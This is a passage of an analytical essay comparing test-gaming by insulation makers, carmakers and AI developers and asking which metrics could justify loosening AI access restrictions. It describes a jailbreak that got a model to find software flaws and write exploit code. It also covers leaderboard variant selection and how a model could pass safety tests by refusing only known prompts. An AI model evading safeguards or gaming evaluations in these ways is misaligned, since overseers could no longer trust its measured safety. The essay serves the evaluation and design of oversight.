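Kingspan maintains that K15 is safe when builders install it correctly in walls that comply with the regulations. Even if that is right, the 2005 and 2014 test results could not establish it, because they came from different foams.

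Kingspan's claims also put pressure on its competitor Celotex. Celotex calculated that between August 2012 and January 2013 it had missed the chance to sell 70,000 square metres of insulation because it had no product for tall buildings. Its staff could not work out how Kingspan had qualified a plastic foam for such buildings. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry holds Celotex responsible for its own dishonesty but concludes that Kingspan created the conditions that encouraged it. Reynaert and Sallee's model of the car market predicts this kind of pressure on a firm whose rivals game tests, and Celotex's internal documents record it.

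### Arconic's missing result

Fabricators could rivet Arconic's panels flat onto a building, or fold them into shallow trays called cassettes and hang these on rails. In December 2004 a French laboratory, CSTB, tested both forms. The riveted panels achieved class B on the European scale, which runs from A1 (best) to F (worst). The laboratory stopped the cassette test after 850 seconds because the panels were releasing heat too quickly.

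Arconic treated the cassette test as a rogue result and told customers that the product was class B in either form. The obvious check was to repeat the test, but Arconic waited until 2011 to do so. The laboratory again had to stop the test early, and the cassettes ended up in class E. By then Claude Wehrle, who handled technical support for Arconic's sales, had told colleagues to keep the cassettes' failure to reach class B "VERY CONFIDENTIAL".

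In January 2008 the British Board of Agrément (BBA), whose certificates builders used as evidence that a product was suitable, certified Arconic's panels. Arconic had given the BBA the test result for riveted panels but withheld the 2004 result for cassette panels, the type used on Grenfell Tower. The BBA learned of the cassette test only in November 2018, from an expert's report to the Grenfell inquiry.

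The riveted result was itself doubtful. In a 2016 email, Wehrle wrote that Arconic had obtained it by "arranging" the system to pass. The inquiry could not establish what he meant, but it noted that the tested panels had a 50-millimetre air gap behind them, when 20 millimetres would have been more realistic.

### Why the outside checks failed

BRE's customers paid it to test their products. The inquiry concluded that Phil Clark, who ran both Celotex tests, knew about the magnesium oxide boards and deliberately left them out of the report. He denied it. There was no evidence that he stood to gain personally, and the inquiry attributed the omission to BRE having grown too close to its clients and put its finances ahead of its independence. But BRE may not have known about Kingspan's substitution, because there was evidence that Meredith had made sure that labels reading "trial" were removed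 from the boards.

The BBA let manufacturers negotiate the wording of their certificates. Its first certificate for K15 included a fire rating that Kingspan had copied from its own brochure, and the BBA had no test evidence for it. When the BBA reviewed Arconic's certificate, it asked in writing at least twelve times between October 2013 and January 2015 whether there was any new information. Arconic did not provide any, and the certificate stayed in force.

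Local Authority Building Control (LABC), which represents the council departments that approve building work, relied heavily on the BBA certificate when it issued its own. LABC's certificate went further than the BBA's by stating that K15 could count as a material of limited combustibility. A director of Rockwool, a rival insulation maker, complained in 2009 that this was wrong. LABC's technical director rejected the complaint without checking the certificate.

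A builder could therefore find the same claim in a brochure and two certificates and reasonably think three sources had confirmed it, although the claim came from Kingspan in every case.

The United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS) was supposed to oversee the bodies that ran the tests. Its policy was to watch a live test of each kind at least once every four years, but between 2008 and 2016 it recorded watching only one BS 8414 test. It also rarely visited without warning. In February 2025 the British government accepted the inquiry's findings and began consulting on new rules for construction products.

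### Daihatsu and the sound product

Daihatsu, Toyota's small-car subsidiary, shows that a firm can rig a test even when its product may be good enough to pass. In April 2023, after a whistleblower's report, it admitted rigging side-collision tests. Daily Sabah puts the number of cars involved at 88,000. Toyota's *Notice of Additional Procedural Irregularities by Daihatsu in Certification Applications* (2023) reports that an independent committee then found 174 further irregularities in 25 categories of test, affecting 64 models and three engines. The oldest irregularity dated from 1989, and Fortune (2023) reports that irregularities became more common from 2014.

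ARY News' *Daihatsu to halt all vehicle shipments* mentions that Daihatsu falsely reported headrest tests and test speeds. In other cases Daihatsu specially prepared the test car by altering the lining of the doors or, in some crash tests, using a timer to fire the airbags.

In an ordinary car, a sensor has to detect the crash and fire the airbag within a fraction of a second. If a timer fires the airbag in a crash test, the test can still show how well the airbag cushions the dummy, but not whether the sensor would have fired it.

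The cars on sale seem to have been mostly sound. Daihatsu said it knew of no accidents caused by the falsification, but this is weak evidence because few cars are in the kind of crash the tests simulate. Top Gear Philippines reported that the cars met government standards. In early 2024 Japan's transport ministry checked the models itself and let most of them return to sale.

Specimen selection can therefore do two kinds of harm. The product may be worse than its test result suggests, as Arconic's cassettes were, which leaves the people who use it less safe than they believe. Even if the product is safe, the regulator cannot use the result to tell it from a dangerous one, and would have approved either. Retesting can later show that the product is safe, but the regulator will still have approved it on a result that could not distinguish it from a dangerous one.

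A firm may rig a test that its product could have passed, because a failed test delays a launch and even a good car can fail through bad luck or a small fault in the set-up. The committee blamed management for pushing short development schedules, and Daily Sabah quotes a description of the company's attitude as "No failure can be forgiven". The committee's report also said that irregularities "would not be detected". An engineer in that position could make failure less likely by specially preparing the car, with little apparent risk of being caught.

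### How repeated attempts turn a failure into a pass

A bad product can also pass by chance. Suppose it has a 20% chance of passing a noisy test, and each attempt is independent. The chance that it fails five times in a row is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so the chance that it passes at least once is about 67%. If the manufacturer reports only a pass, the report is accurate about that test but omits the other attempts.

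Now suppose that a good product passes 80% of the time, and that half of all products are good. The last column shows what a buyer can conclude from a single reported pass if every manufacturer may make the same number of private attempts:

| Private attempts | Poor product passes at least once | Good product passes at least once | Chance that a product with a pass is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 80% | 80% |
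| 2 | 36% | 96% | 73% |
| 5 | 67% | Over 99% | 60% |
| 10 | 89% | Over 99% | 53% |

Without any test, the buyer would put the chance at 50%. A pass after one attempt raises it to 80%, but a pass after up to ten hidden attempts leaves it barely above 50%.

The large fire tests don't fit this calculation very well. Celotex and Kingspan changed the wall or the foam between attempts, so the attempts were not independent repeats. The tests were also expensive, and after the first failure Roper did not expect Celotex to pay for a second test.

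Celotex's measurements of how well its boards insulated are a much closer match. The relevant standard required a value that at least 90% of production would meet. From at least 2009, Celotex measured the boards several times a day, kept the most favourable figure and hid the practice from the BBA's auditors. If five measurements scatter around the true value in a bell curve, the best of them will on average be about 1.2 standard deviations better than the true value.

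A firm can make this kind of selection when it supplies the item, may repeat the test privately and decides which results to disclose. An AI developer is in the same position when it privately tries several versions of a model before entering the best one on a public leaderboard.

A test can allow repeats without letting one lucky specimen decide the outcome. In the European fire test that Arconic used, the laboratory averages the results of at least three specimens. If the average falls short, it can test two more, but it must then discard the best and worst of the five. But this rule applies only within a single test. Arconic could still withhold the whole cassette test, because the laboratory's reports were confidential to the customer.

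## Which measurements could justify loosening AI restrictions

The carmakers, banks and insulation makers were all tested on their own products or balance sheets. A rule for loosening restrictions on an AI model could similarly measure what the model can do. It could also measure the safeguards against misuse, or how well society would cope with misuse. Concluding that wider access is safe requires a different inference for each kind of measurement.

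| What the rule measures | Example of a metric | The inference |
|---|---|---|
| The model's capability | Share of the software flaws in a benchmark that the model finds | A model that finds few of them would be little help to an attacker |
| The strength of the safeguards | Share of attempts with a known bypass that the safeguards block | The safeguards would also stop bypasses that nobody has found yet |
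| Society's readiness | Share of known software flaws that have a repair | Attackers would find few unrepaired flaws, on the list or off it |

CyberGym, an academic benchmark, is an example of the first kind. *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reports that language models found under 20% of the benchmark's software vulnerabilities at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026. A rule that allowed the release only of models scoring below 30% would have allowed the models of early 2025. It would permanently block the best current ones, because a finished model does not become less capable over time.

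A capability rule can therefore loosen over time only if it compares a model with what people can already use. That comparison is reasonable for a single release, but the permitted increases add up. If each release may beat the best public model by five percentage points, ten releases could raise the best public score from 35% to 85%, even though each developer could truthfully say that its own model added little.

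A developer can improve safeguards without making the model weaker. But they help only while the developer runs the model, since anyone who has the published parameters can remove the safeguards. Readiness can improve while the model and its safeguards stay the same, but people other than the developer do most of that work.

### Proposals for staged access

Researchers wrote about holding a capability back while defences catch up before developers did so with their models. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), Bernardi and colleagues argued that restrictions on developers become harder to sustain as a given capability gets cheaper to build, so society also has to learn to avoid, withstand and repair the harm. In 2025 the policy researcher Helen Toner used the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between a capability's first appearance in a leading model and its spread to everyone.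 The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) proposed differential access, which gives defenders a capability earlier or more fully than other people.

These ideas call for different measurements. A buffer lasts until other developers catch up, whether or not anyone has repaired anything by then, so the useful measurement is a forecast of how soon that will happen. Differential access requires a judgement about each applicant. Only a rule that keeps restrictions in place until defences are ready needs a measure of readiness.

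### Mythos and Fable in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. This programme, Project Glasswing, was meant to let them find and repair flaws in important software before attackers had similar tools. On 2 June Anthropic extended it to about 150 more organisations. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. It required highly robust safeguards before such capabilities could be offered to everyone, but gave no numerical threshold for them. Neither Anthropic nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built such safeguards.

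A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of trusted partners. Both run on the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards. South China Morning Post's *Anthropic opens powerful Mythos AI model to public* (2026) quotes an Anthropic manager's example of a student who asks for help finding flaws in code. Fable 5 would refuse, and an older model, Opus 4.8, would answer instead. Fable 5 offered the public the model's other abilities and withheld the dangerous ones, so the release did not simply contradict the statement of 2 June, but it made public safety depend on the safeguards.

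On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off both models for all foreign nationals, including the company's own employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a jailbreak, a way round a model's safeguards. They had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

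Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* called the finding narrow. It argued that recalling models over such findings across the industry would stop nearly all new releases. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law. It also said that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic's account of the evidence deserves some caution because the company wanted the order lifted.

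Security professionals also objected, arguing that limits on access put defenders at a disadvantage (iTnews, *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models*). This argument is persuasive for Mythos 5, which Anthropic had given to selected defenders. It is weaker for Fable 5, which already refused most security work, so defenders who lost it mainly lost a good general programming tool.

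The argument also depends on what attackers could do with other models. If those models could do everything in Amazon's report, the order hindered defenders while denying attackers very little. But a bypass that reaches a minor ability might, with more work, reach a serious one, so a pause could be worth the harm to defenders until somebody had checked whether it did.

The government restored access in stages. On 26 June it approved Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 access for trusted cyber defenders* (Constantin, 2026) reports that this followed two weeks of intensive negotiations. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that monitors requests and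 answers and blocks those that look dangerous. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the classifier blocks the technique from Amazon's report in over 99% of cases.

### What the 99% figure shows

Several groups had tested Fable 5 by then, but they had tested different things.

| Who tested | What they tested | Result, as Anthropic reports it |
|---|---|---|
| The US government, the UK AI Security Institute, private organisations and Anthropic's own teams, before release | The original safeguards, for thousands of hours in total | No universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities |
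| Amazon researchers | The original safeguards | One bypass, which Anthropic considers minor |
| Anthropic, after the order | Whether other models could produce the same output | Several weaker models found the same flaws, and every model tested could write the same demonstration |
| The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | The original and the new safeguards | Both "extraordinarily strong" |

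CAISI is part of the Department of Commerce, which had negotiated with Anthropic over the order. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) also reports CAISI's verdict only as Anthropic relayed it. The verdict covers both the original and the new safeguards, so it is little evidence of what the new classifier added.

The 99% figure applies to one technique. In its announcement, Anthropic does not give the number of attempts or say who counted them. Even for that technique, a small failure rate matters if an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and Anthropic monitors for misuse, so this estimate is pessimistic. Anthropic also says the answers that get through may not be detailed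 enough to help an attacker.

The 99% figure is much weaker evidence about unknown techniques, because Anthropic trained the classifier to block the behaviour in Amazon's report and then reported how well it blocked the technique in that report. Similarly, a carmaker that reduces a car's emissions on one speed schedule has shown little about its emissions in other driving conditions. The classifier may well block other techniques that produce the same behaviour, but the figure does not measure that.

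Testing with new bypass techniques would provide better evidence, but it takes many of them. If testers devised 20 bypasses that the developer had never seen and all 20 failed, one in seven bypasses of that kind could still plausibly work. The result would also provide little evidence about whether an attacker could succeed with a different kind.

A count of blocked attacks is also a weak measure because a classifier can block every attack by blocking every request. Anthropic admits that the new classifier interrupts harmless programming requests more often. A rule based on safeguards would also need to limit false alarms, or it would reward developers for making their models useless for ordinary security work.

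When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic said that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak for it. Its statement of 12 June had said that universal jailbreaks would probably turn up eventually. It opened a programme through which outside researchers could report bypasses, and it began drafting a common severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The draft scores a jailbreak on four criteria:

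- how far it takes the user beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack
- how easily other people could find it

The first criterion has the same weakness as a relative capability rule. A jailbreak's score falls when better models become widely available, even if the developer hasn't changed its safeguards. Anthropic and some of its partners also develop models that would be judged on the scale. That doesn't make the scale wrong, and they know more about jailbreaks than most outsiders, but a government that used the scores to decide on access would be relying on a measure written by the firms it regulates.

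### Testing the user

On 21 August Anthropic made Mythos 5 available to more defenders through its security product and announced a $35 million fund for open-source software, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) then introduced three tiers of access on 6 October. All three include the Mythos models, and the safeguards loosen as the tiers rise. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out the terms:

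| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Responding to incidents, analysing malicious software, checking flaws | Authorised attacks on systems to find weak points, writing exploits | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
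| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None; reviewed with the US government |

Here the approval test assesses the applicant. Anthropic checks applicants' identities, and for the second tier it also wants evidence such as professional certifications or a redacted test report. Applicants attest to their own security controls, such as background checks and strong login methods. Anthropic infers that a verified professional will use the model for defence and prevent thieves from getting access to it. As a further check, it requires most users in the programme to let it retain their data so that it can look for misuse.

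In April, only about 50 organisations had access to a Mythos model. By October, any individual researcher with a paid account could apply for access. Two days after announcing the tiers, Anthropic (2026) wrote that its partners' work had not yet reduced cyber risk enough, so society's readiness had not triggered the change.

Defenders use the model to find and repair flaws, so withholding it from them until the flaws are repaired would delay the repairs. A readiness metric makes more sense as a condition for the last step, when attackers also get access.

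### The vulnerability ledger

Anthropic's public ledger of flaws that its models have found in open-source software shows how such a metric might behave. It lists flaws that the company has reported, or plans to report, to the software's maintainers, who are often volunteers. Anthropic does not use the ledger to decide who gets access, so nobody has had that reason to game it.

The security company VulnCheck counted the ledger's entries as of 2 November 2026, and *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports the results. Anthropic's models had produced 37,966 findings, of which 7,349 were in the ledger. Excluding duplicates and withdrawn entries left 5,276. Of these, 217 were marked "fixed", 4,866 more had gone to maintainers, and Anthropic had not yet reported the other 193.

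Suppose a rule loosens access restrictions once 90% of known flaws have a repair. If "known" means reported, the share is 217 ÷ (217 + 4,866), or about 4%. Maintainers would have to repair another 4,358 to reach 90%.

But somebody could propose counting a flaw as known only after its maintainer has acknowledged the report. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that maintainers had acknowledged 240 reports, including all 217 that they fixed. The share of known flaws that had been fixed would become 217 ÷ 240, or just over 90%, and the rule would relax access even though nobody had repaired anything else. The actual number of acknowledged findings on 2 November was 3,635, according to Anthropic's disclosure dashboard (2026).

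The narrower definition, which counts only the flaws that maintainers acknowledge, is defensible because some reports are wrong. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 25 he had assessed by early November, 19 did not describe vulnerabilities and six were of low severity. Anthropic sent 3,225 of its reports directly to maintainers without an independent check, and warns that these may include false alarms. Counting them all as unrepaired flaws would make society look less ready than it is. But the narrower definition can overstate readiness, because a maintainer who ignores every report improves the score.

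The choice of definition makes a large difference even with real figures:

| Repaired flaws | Divided by | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 217 marked fixed in the ledger | 37,966 findings of any kind | 0.6% |
| 217 marked fixed in the ledger | 5,083 fixed or reported | 4% |
| 629 patched, on the dashboard | 5,087 reported | 12% |
| 629 patched, on the dashboard | 3,635 acknowledged | 17% |

The last share is only approximate, because some of the 629 patches came from maintainers who never replied. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains why the two repair counts differ. The dashboard's 629 includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have since released a fix, while 217 is the number marked "fixed" in the ledger. KIberblick concludes that VulnCheck's figures are correct, but that VulnCheck's choice of the smaller count makes the repair rate look worse. It also notes that VulnCheck sells vulnerability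 data. Anthropic has an interest in a higher repair rate, so neither count comes from a neutral party.

The two counts also show different amounts of progress. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that the ledger gained only 15 fixes between early September and early November, while Anthropic's models produced 11,813 more findings. But the dashboard's count of patched flaws rose by 208 from the 421 that Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) reports for September.

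Even at the faster rate of about 100 a month, maintainers would need roughly three years to patch 90% of the flaws that Anthropic had already reported. In June, Anthropic forecast that other companies would build similar models in 6 to 12 months. A strict readiness rule could therefore still hold back one developer's model long after attackers had an alternative. That is an argument against applying such a rule to a single developer, and it also gives anyone who wants an easier definition of readiness a good reason to cite in public.

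Even an honestly reported 90% would leave other gaps. Anthropic notes that releasing a patch does not mean people have installed it. The ledger also covers only open-source software, and KIberblick points out that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco can repair flaws in their own products without appearing in it. No list includes the flaws that attackers will find before anyone else does.

### How the four forms of gaming could affect readiness

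Changing which flaws count, as in the example of the 240, is specimen selection. It can also be done more subtly. A rule might sensibly count only severe flaws, but then whoever rates severity also decides how long the list is. Garrity looked at flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them as critical or high, and the maintainers 51.3%. Switching from Claude's ratings to the maintainers' would shorten the list by over 40% without any repairs.

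Researchers could window-dress the share of listed flaws that have a repair by delaying when they add new ones. Suppose a list has 1,000 flaws, of which 900 have a repair, and researchers then find 200 more that have none. If they add these at once, the share drops from 90% to 75%. If they wait until the day after the measurement, the measured share is still 90%.

It would be hard to prove that anyone had delayed deliberately, because honest delays are common. Anthropic adds to its ledger in large, infrequent batches and says that a shortage of people to check findings holds up its reports. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the November update also lowered the number of reported flaws because many were found to be duplicates. Removing duplicates is good record-keeping, but it can also raise the share of flaws repaired, and an outsider who saw only that percentage could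 not tell why it had risen.

The software equivalent of test-cycle optimisation would be for developers to work on whatever raises their score. If every flaw counts equally, the easiest way to reach 90% is to repair the easiest 90 in every 100, and the remaining ten may be the ones an attacker would most like to have. A programmer can also write a patch that blocks the attack demonstrated in a report without fixing the underlying mistake. The flaw would then count as repaired, although a slightly different attack would still work.

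It is harder to imagine a defeat device for a list of flaws, but one becomes possible once an auditor checks the machines themselves. An auditor might scan the internet for computers that still run a vulnerable version of some program. A company could set its network to refuse connections from the auditor's scanner and accept everyone else's. The auditor would then miss the company's vulnerable computers, which attackers could break into as easily as before.

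An organisation that benefits from the restriction could also push the number down, much as carmakers declared high emissions when these would set the baseline for a later target. For example, one that already has privileged access to a model may want its competitors to wait, so it could send maintainers thousands of unchecked reports. These would lengthen the list and take up time the maintainers need for repairs.

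### Who supplies the number and who gains

A readiness metric usually separates the parties that supply the number from those that gain by it.

| Party | What it contributes to the number | What it gains or loses when access loosens |
|---|---|---|
| AI developer | Finds flaws and decides when to list them | Can sell the capability to more customers |
| Software makers and maintainers | Acknowledge reports and write repairs | Get a better tool, but face better-equipped attackers |
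| Defenders, such as hospitals and utilities | Install the repairs | The same, and suffer most of the damage if the number is wrong |
| Government | Defines the metric and may audit it | Can claim success, but takes the blame for a disaster |
| Groups that want the parameters published | Usually nothing, though they can lobby over the definition | Get the model |

This separation offers some protection against gaming, because maintainers do most of the work that should raise the number, and many of them have little reason to exaggerate it. A hospital that hides its unrepaired machines from an auditor may avoid embarrassment, but it also raises the chance that developers will release a tool criminals could use against it.

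The protection is incomplete because a party that gains from looser restrictions can raise a share by influencing only its numerator or its denominator. In the ledger example, maintainers supply the repairs, but the developer largely determines which flaws the total includes. The officials who write the definition may want a high share as much as the developer does if their administration has promised to have defences ready by a certain date.

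A developer can also raise the number honestly by paying for repairs, but persuading a committee to count only acknowledged flaws would cost far less. Anthropic's whole $35 million open-source fund would provide about $8,000 for each of the 4,358 repairs missing from the example.

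## Whether AI developers face the same incentives

A developer will bother to influence a measurement only if it has something to gain. The case for expecting AI developers to game approval tests is an argument by analogy with carmakers, banks and insulation makers. It has five premises:

1. Early approval is worth a lot to the developer.
2. A model can pass the test without the performance that the test stands for.
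3. The developer controls the model under test, the conditions or the evidence.
4. Outsiders are unlikely to discover the gaming, or will take a long time.
5. The expected penalty is smaller than the gain.

If all five conditions hold, gaming the tests is profitable for an AI developer for the same reasons it is for a carmaker. The last two conditions have to be considered together, because even certain detection doesn't deter gaming if the penalty is trivial.

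Most of the AI evidence comes from leaderboards and benchmarks, which don't determine whether a developer may sell its product. Developers want high scores on these, but they would often want low scores on a test for dangerous abilities. Leaderboards and benchmarks are still the closest thing to a record of how developers behave when a score matters to them.

### What a few months are worth

A carmaker that complies honestly has to pay for better parts, but for an AI developer much of the burden would be delay, which matters because AI models go out of date quickly. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) report in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that a Google model took first place on a leading public leaderboard on 14 November 2024, an OpenAI model replaced it on the 20th, and a newer Google model regained first place on the 21st.

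A car model might sell for seven years, so a month's delay takes up about 1% of its time on the market. If an AI model stays ahead of its rivals for six months, the same delay uses up a sixth of its lead. The sums are also large. The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026) puts OpenAI's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $10 billion, or about $109 million a day.

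But most of that revenue doesn't depend on any one launch. A developer waiting for approval keeps selling its older models, and it can sometimes sell the new one with the dangerous abilities blocked, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. Early approval is worth only the extra revenue from the withheld model or abilities, which is much harder to estimate.

A developer's incentive to cheat also depends on whether its competitors are restricted too. A developer restricted alone can lose customers to rivals. When a readiness metric holds back the whole industry, customers have nowhere else to go, and a developer that games the metric bears the risk alone while its competitors share the benefit. Each firm then has less reason to cheat, but the firms still have a strong incentive to lobby together, as the European carmakers did over plug-in hybrids.

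### Scores that don't carry over

The leaderboard in Singh and colleagues' account is Chatbot Arena, which an organisation called LMArena runs. A visitor types a request, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. LMArena turns the votes into scores, on a scale where the share of votes that a model wins against a rival d points below it is

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

A lead of 100 points therefore means winning about 64% of the votes.

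Singh and colleagues tested how much a developer could gain by training on Arena data. They trained versions of a model on the same budget, varying the share of Arena data from 0% to 70%. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, an offline test with similar prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it improved little on other tasks.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses an AI judge instead of human voters. Singh and colleagues cite a 98.6% correlation between ArenaHard results and LMArena's, but a correlation across existing models may not hold for one trained to do well on the test. LMArena is therefore right that the experiment doesn't show how far a model would climb on its leaderboard, though the experiment does show that training can double a model's result on a test without much improvement elsewhere.

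Other technology firms have deliberately gamed tests. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) cites smartphones with software that speeds them up during common benchmarks, and HP printers that accepted other companies' ink cartridges during testing but later rejected them. HP had programmed the change to start several months after a software update, which made it harder to detect.

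Scores can also mislead when nobody has gamed them. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, although the two are roughly level on Epoch AI's index of benchmarks. The tasks come from one employer, so another might find a different gap. The result is good evidence that benchmarks can miss a large difference in usefulness, but it doesn't show whether OpenAI prepared its model for the benchmarks.

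However, models that score much higher on benchmarks have usually become much more capable in other ways too. When GPT-5.6 Sol did badly on a reasoning benchmark in July 2026, OpenAI was puzzled, because the model had already solved long-standing open problems in mathematics (OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026)). Preparing a model for a leaderboard would not enable it to solve such problems.

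This is a good reason to trust large differences in capability scores. It is a weaker reason to trust safety tests, which usually check whether a model refrains from doing something. A model can learn to refuse the requests that testers are known to use and still comply with slightly different ones.

### The Maverick variant

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model. A version named "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental" briefly ranked second on Chatbot Arena, but it was different from the model people could download.

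LMArena published more than 2,000 of the variant's contests. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the variant consistently gave longer answers with more formatting and frequent emoticons. LMArena then tested the downloadable model, which did worse than several older rivals, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to AiNews.

Meta replied that it experiments with many versions and that this one was optimised for chat. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that the rules did not expressly forbid customised versions and that Meta had labelled its entry as experimental. But Meta had not said that the result didn't apply to the model it was giving away. In a statement that Willison (2025) quotes, LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to please human voters. LMArena changed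 its rules afterwards.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, was blunter when he left the company. He told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" because the team had used different models for different benchmarks (The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*). He was leaving on bad terms to start his own company, so he had less reason than most to protect Meta, but he was in a good position to know.

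This was specimen selection, similar to Kingspan's use of a passing result from a foam it never sold, except that Kingspan's test report gave the trial foam the same name as the product.

### Choosing the best of 27

Singh and colleagues found that Meta privately tested 27 variants on the main leaderboard before releasing Llama 4, and another 16 on the leaderboard for models that handle images. Google tested ten on the main leaderboard. A developer could see how each variant scored and publish only the best.

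How much this helps is in dispute. If the variants' scores scatter in a bell curve, the best of 10 will on average be 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 20 will be 1.87 above it, and the best of 50 will be 2.25 above it. The published estimates of the gain therefore imply very different amounts of scatter:

| Estimate | Variants | Gain in points | Implied standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
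| Singh and colleagues, summary of findings | 10 | About 100 | 65 |
| Singh and colleagues, fuller account | 20 | About 50 | 27 |
| LMArena | 50 | About 11 | 5 |

Singh and colleagues' two figures come from simulations and don't agree with each other. LMArena objects that the researchers chose the amount of scatter arbitrarily. The table supports the objection, since a suitable choice of scatter can produce almost any gain.

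Their experiment on the real leaderboard is more useful. They entered the same model twice under different names. One copy scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena replies, correctly, that the margins of error of about 20 points either way overlap, but a developer that can discard the lower score still benefits from this noise. With margins of that size, the best of 27 identical copies would enter the leaderboard with a score about 20 points too high.

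LMArena has a better answer, which is that the effect of luck shrinks as people keep voting after the release. Once there are as many new votes as earlier ones, the error will have roughly halved.

Real differences between variants persist. Singh and colleagues also entered two versions of a larger model, each slightly better on different benchmarks. The versions scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. That gap is harder to attribute to chance. LMArena thinks it is good if its leaderboard helps developers find their best model. That is reasonable as long as voters prefer the answers that serve people best in ordinary use, but the Maverick variant suggests that voters also reward length and emoticons.

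Both sides have an interest in the outcome. Many of Singh's colleagues work for Cohere, which enters its own models on the leaderboard, and LMArena was defending its product. Singh and colleagues say only favoured firms knew they could test many variants. LMArena says its policy had been public since March 2024 and applied to everyone. It also says it had helped Cohere test nine models that year, more than it had for OpenAI or xAI.

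Singh and colleagues want LMArena to publish every score and suggest a limit of three private variants at a time. LMArena planned a milder change. If a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, the score would count as provisional until 2,000 fresh votes had come in.

### Two scores for one model

A developer can also gain from the choice of test conditions without hiding anything. ARC Prize runs ARC-AGI-3, its benchmark of unfamiliar games without instructions, with two setups. The standard setup gives every model the same simple interface and lets it carry forward the notes it selects. The adapted setup uses the developer's own features, which for OpenAI's models means preserving their hidden reasoning between moves and condensing long conversations.

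GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on the adapted setup and 70.3% on the standard one, according to ARC Prize figures Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. The choice of setup can reverse a ranking. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup, ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra, but ARC Prize's *Results* lists it at 97.7%, behind GPT-6.2's 100%.

This is a disclosed difference in conditions, not cheating. The standard setup discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every action. Customers can use the features that prevent this, so the adapted score may be closer to ordinary use. ARC Prize replied to OpenAI in July that a common setup keeps comparisons fair (The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*). Both arguments are sound, because the standard setup compares models under equal conditions and the adapted one measures what a model can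 do with its maker's tools.

ARC Prize now publishes both results, which matters because developers will advertise the higher one. OpenAI's launch announcement for the previous model, *GPT-6 Astra*, reported a score of 99.9%. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that the model had scored 62.7% on the standard setup.

A restriction would reverse this preference. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for six settings of how much the model reasons before acting. Scores range from 17.5% to 62.7% on the standard setup and are all above 96% on the adapted one. Suppose a rule restricted any model that scored above 50% on a test of some dangerous ability, and scores on that test varied as much as these. A developer free to choose the conditions could report 17.5% and avoid the restriction, even though the same model could score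 above 96% with an adapted setup.

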